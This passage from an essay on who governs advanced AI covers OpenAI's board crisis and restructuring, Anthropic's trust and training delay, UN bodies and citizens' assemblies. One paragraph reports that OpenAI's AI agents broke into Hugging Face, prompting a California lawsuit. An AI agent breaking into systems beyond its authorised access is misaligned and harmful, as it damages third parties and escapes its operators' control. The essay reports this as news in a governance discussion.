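For a while the answer was supposed to be the charity's board, which controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the board had gone. The board's legal power to remove him had little effect once the employees and the main investor refused to accept the decision.

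American law also lets a state's attorney general act to protect a charity's purpose, because the charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say when it wanted to restructure. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the charity's control over the business. In October, the attorneys general allowed it to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

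Their conditions were fairly strong. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

Voters elect both attorneys general and can remove them, which makes them better representatives than a board that picks its own members. But California and Delaware together have about 41 million people, or one in every 200 on Earth, and a Kenyan who thinks the conditions are too weak cannot vote for or against either official.

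The courts have not filled this gap. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict left open what a duty to humanity requires. Musk also got as far as he did because he was a donor, and someone whose only claim was being human would not have.

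States can sue over particular harms. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The state alleged that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Courts are used to claims about carelessness and can decide this one without working out what humanity is owed.

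### Anthropic's trust, and a six-week delay

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation founded by former OpenAI employees, tried to build a check into the company itself. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would, over time, gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trust's stated purpose refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity".

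The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this power as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable when five outsiders may control the company. But it also lets shareholders remove a restraint that is meant to apply to them. The company and some of its larger shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue when any public benefit corporation neglects its public purpose, and its directors owe no legal duty to the people who were meant to benefit.

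On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

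Amodei needed nobody's permission to wait, but his decision doesn't bind other companies, which could follow him or use the six weeks to catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is presumably so low because most of the research would continue during the delay, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

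The decision is stronger evidence that one company can choose to wait than that waiting alone will achieve much. It also leaves Anthropic to decide what happens in January. The same people who chose to wait will decide when security and alignment have improved enough to start, and starting is what puts other people at risk.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence in a yearly report. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026, where governments, companies and others discuss what to do. Neither body deals with military AI, a large omission if the most dangerous systems turn out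 to be secret military ones.

Aguirre recounts that when the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel warned on the Monday that safeguards were "unravelling", and that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared the same day that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls, and Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

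It is strange that three company heads briefed the Security Council on how the world should control their own industry. They know things the diplomats don't, so it would have been foolish not to hear them. But the council could invite them because they had built the technology, while the people exposed to its risks had no comparable access except through their governments.

On 23 November Guterres went further, and Al Jazeera reported that he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, well before that deadline. He speaks for the world more often than almost anyone, but a Secretary-General needs the Security Council's recommendation to get the job, so any of its five permanent members could have vetoed him.

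Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group of six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

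These bodies have very different powers:

| Body | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | what it reports about the evidence | what governments do about it |
| Global Dialogue | what governments talk about | any binding rule |
| Secretary-General | what to propose, and whom to bring together | whether states agree |
| General Assembly | recommendations, and the UN's own budget and bodies | AI rules that bind a state |
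| Security Council | measures that bind every UN member, including the use of force | anything that a permanent member vetoes |
| Signatories of the Paris Call | their own tests and warnings | what the other companies and countries do |

Unlike the other institutions in this table, the Security Council can order states to do things they haven't agreed to. In 2004 it used this power on a comparable subject, requiring every country to pass laws to keep terrorists from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could in principle require laws on very large AI training runs too, if it decided that they threatened international peace.

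But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The council can bind Brazil or Nigeria, but it can bind the countries most likely to build a superintelligence only if they agree. The proposed council of the United States and China has the same weakness, with fewer members. There is also no clear way to appeal a Security Council decision, and the International Court of Justice has never overturned one. Trump's speech makes an American vote for binding AI rules unlikely for now.

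### Citizens chosen by lot

Governments have also begun to ask ordinary people about AI in more depth than a poll allows. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it chose 60 residents by lot, gave them several weekends with experts, and asked what they wanted from European policy on AI. The residents were free to make any recommendation but had no power to decide policy.

The people in such an assembly have an unusual kind of authority. Nobody chose them, which would normally be a defect, but it also means that parties, donors and companies had no say in selecting them. Voters can't remove them, but they serve for only a few weekends. Their answer has no legal force, so people who dislike it don't need a court to overturn it, and a powerful government that objects can ignore it.

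Whether citizens' assemblies matter depends on what the government has promised to do with their recommendations. Ireland asked 99 citizens about its abortion law in 2016 and 2017. They recommended a change, parliament put the question to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He then rejected a few and parliament weakened others, which annoyed many of the convention's members.

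An assembly of 100 people from around the world met online in 2021, before that year's climate summit in Glasgow. The assembly had no parliament to report to and could not trigger a referendum. A world assembly on superintelligence would start with the same problem. The 22 countries that declared in September that AI must stay under human control could solve part of it by promising beforehand to put the assembly's recommendations to a vote in their parliaments. This would not bind the United States or China, but elected politicians in those 22 countries would have to vote on the recommendations in public.
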